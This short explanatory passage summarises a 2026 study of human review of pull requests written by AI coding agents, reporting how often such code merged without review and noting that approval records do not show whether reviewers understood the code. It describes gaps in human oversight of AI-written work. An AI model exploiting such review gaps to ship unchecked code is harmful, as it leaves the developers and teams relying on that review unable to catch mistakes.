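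Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents in their sample had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. They also analysed developers' blog posts and online discussions, and built a theory in which the effect of AI on review depends on the team's expertise and how it organises the work. That theory reflects what developers believe and still needs testing.

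In 40% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. AI-written code gets more independent human review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The records show that someone approved the code, but not whether that person understood it well enough to find a mistake.
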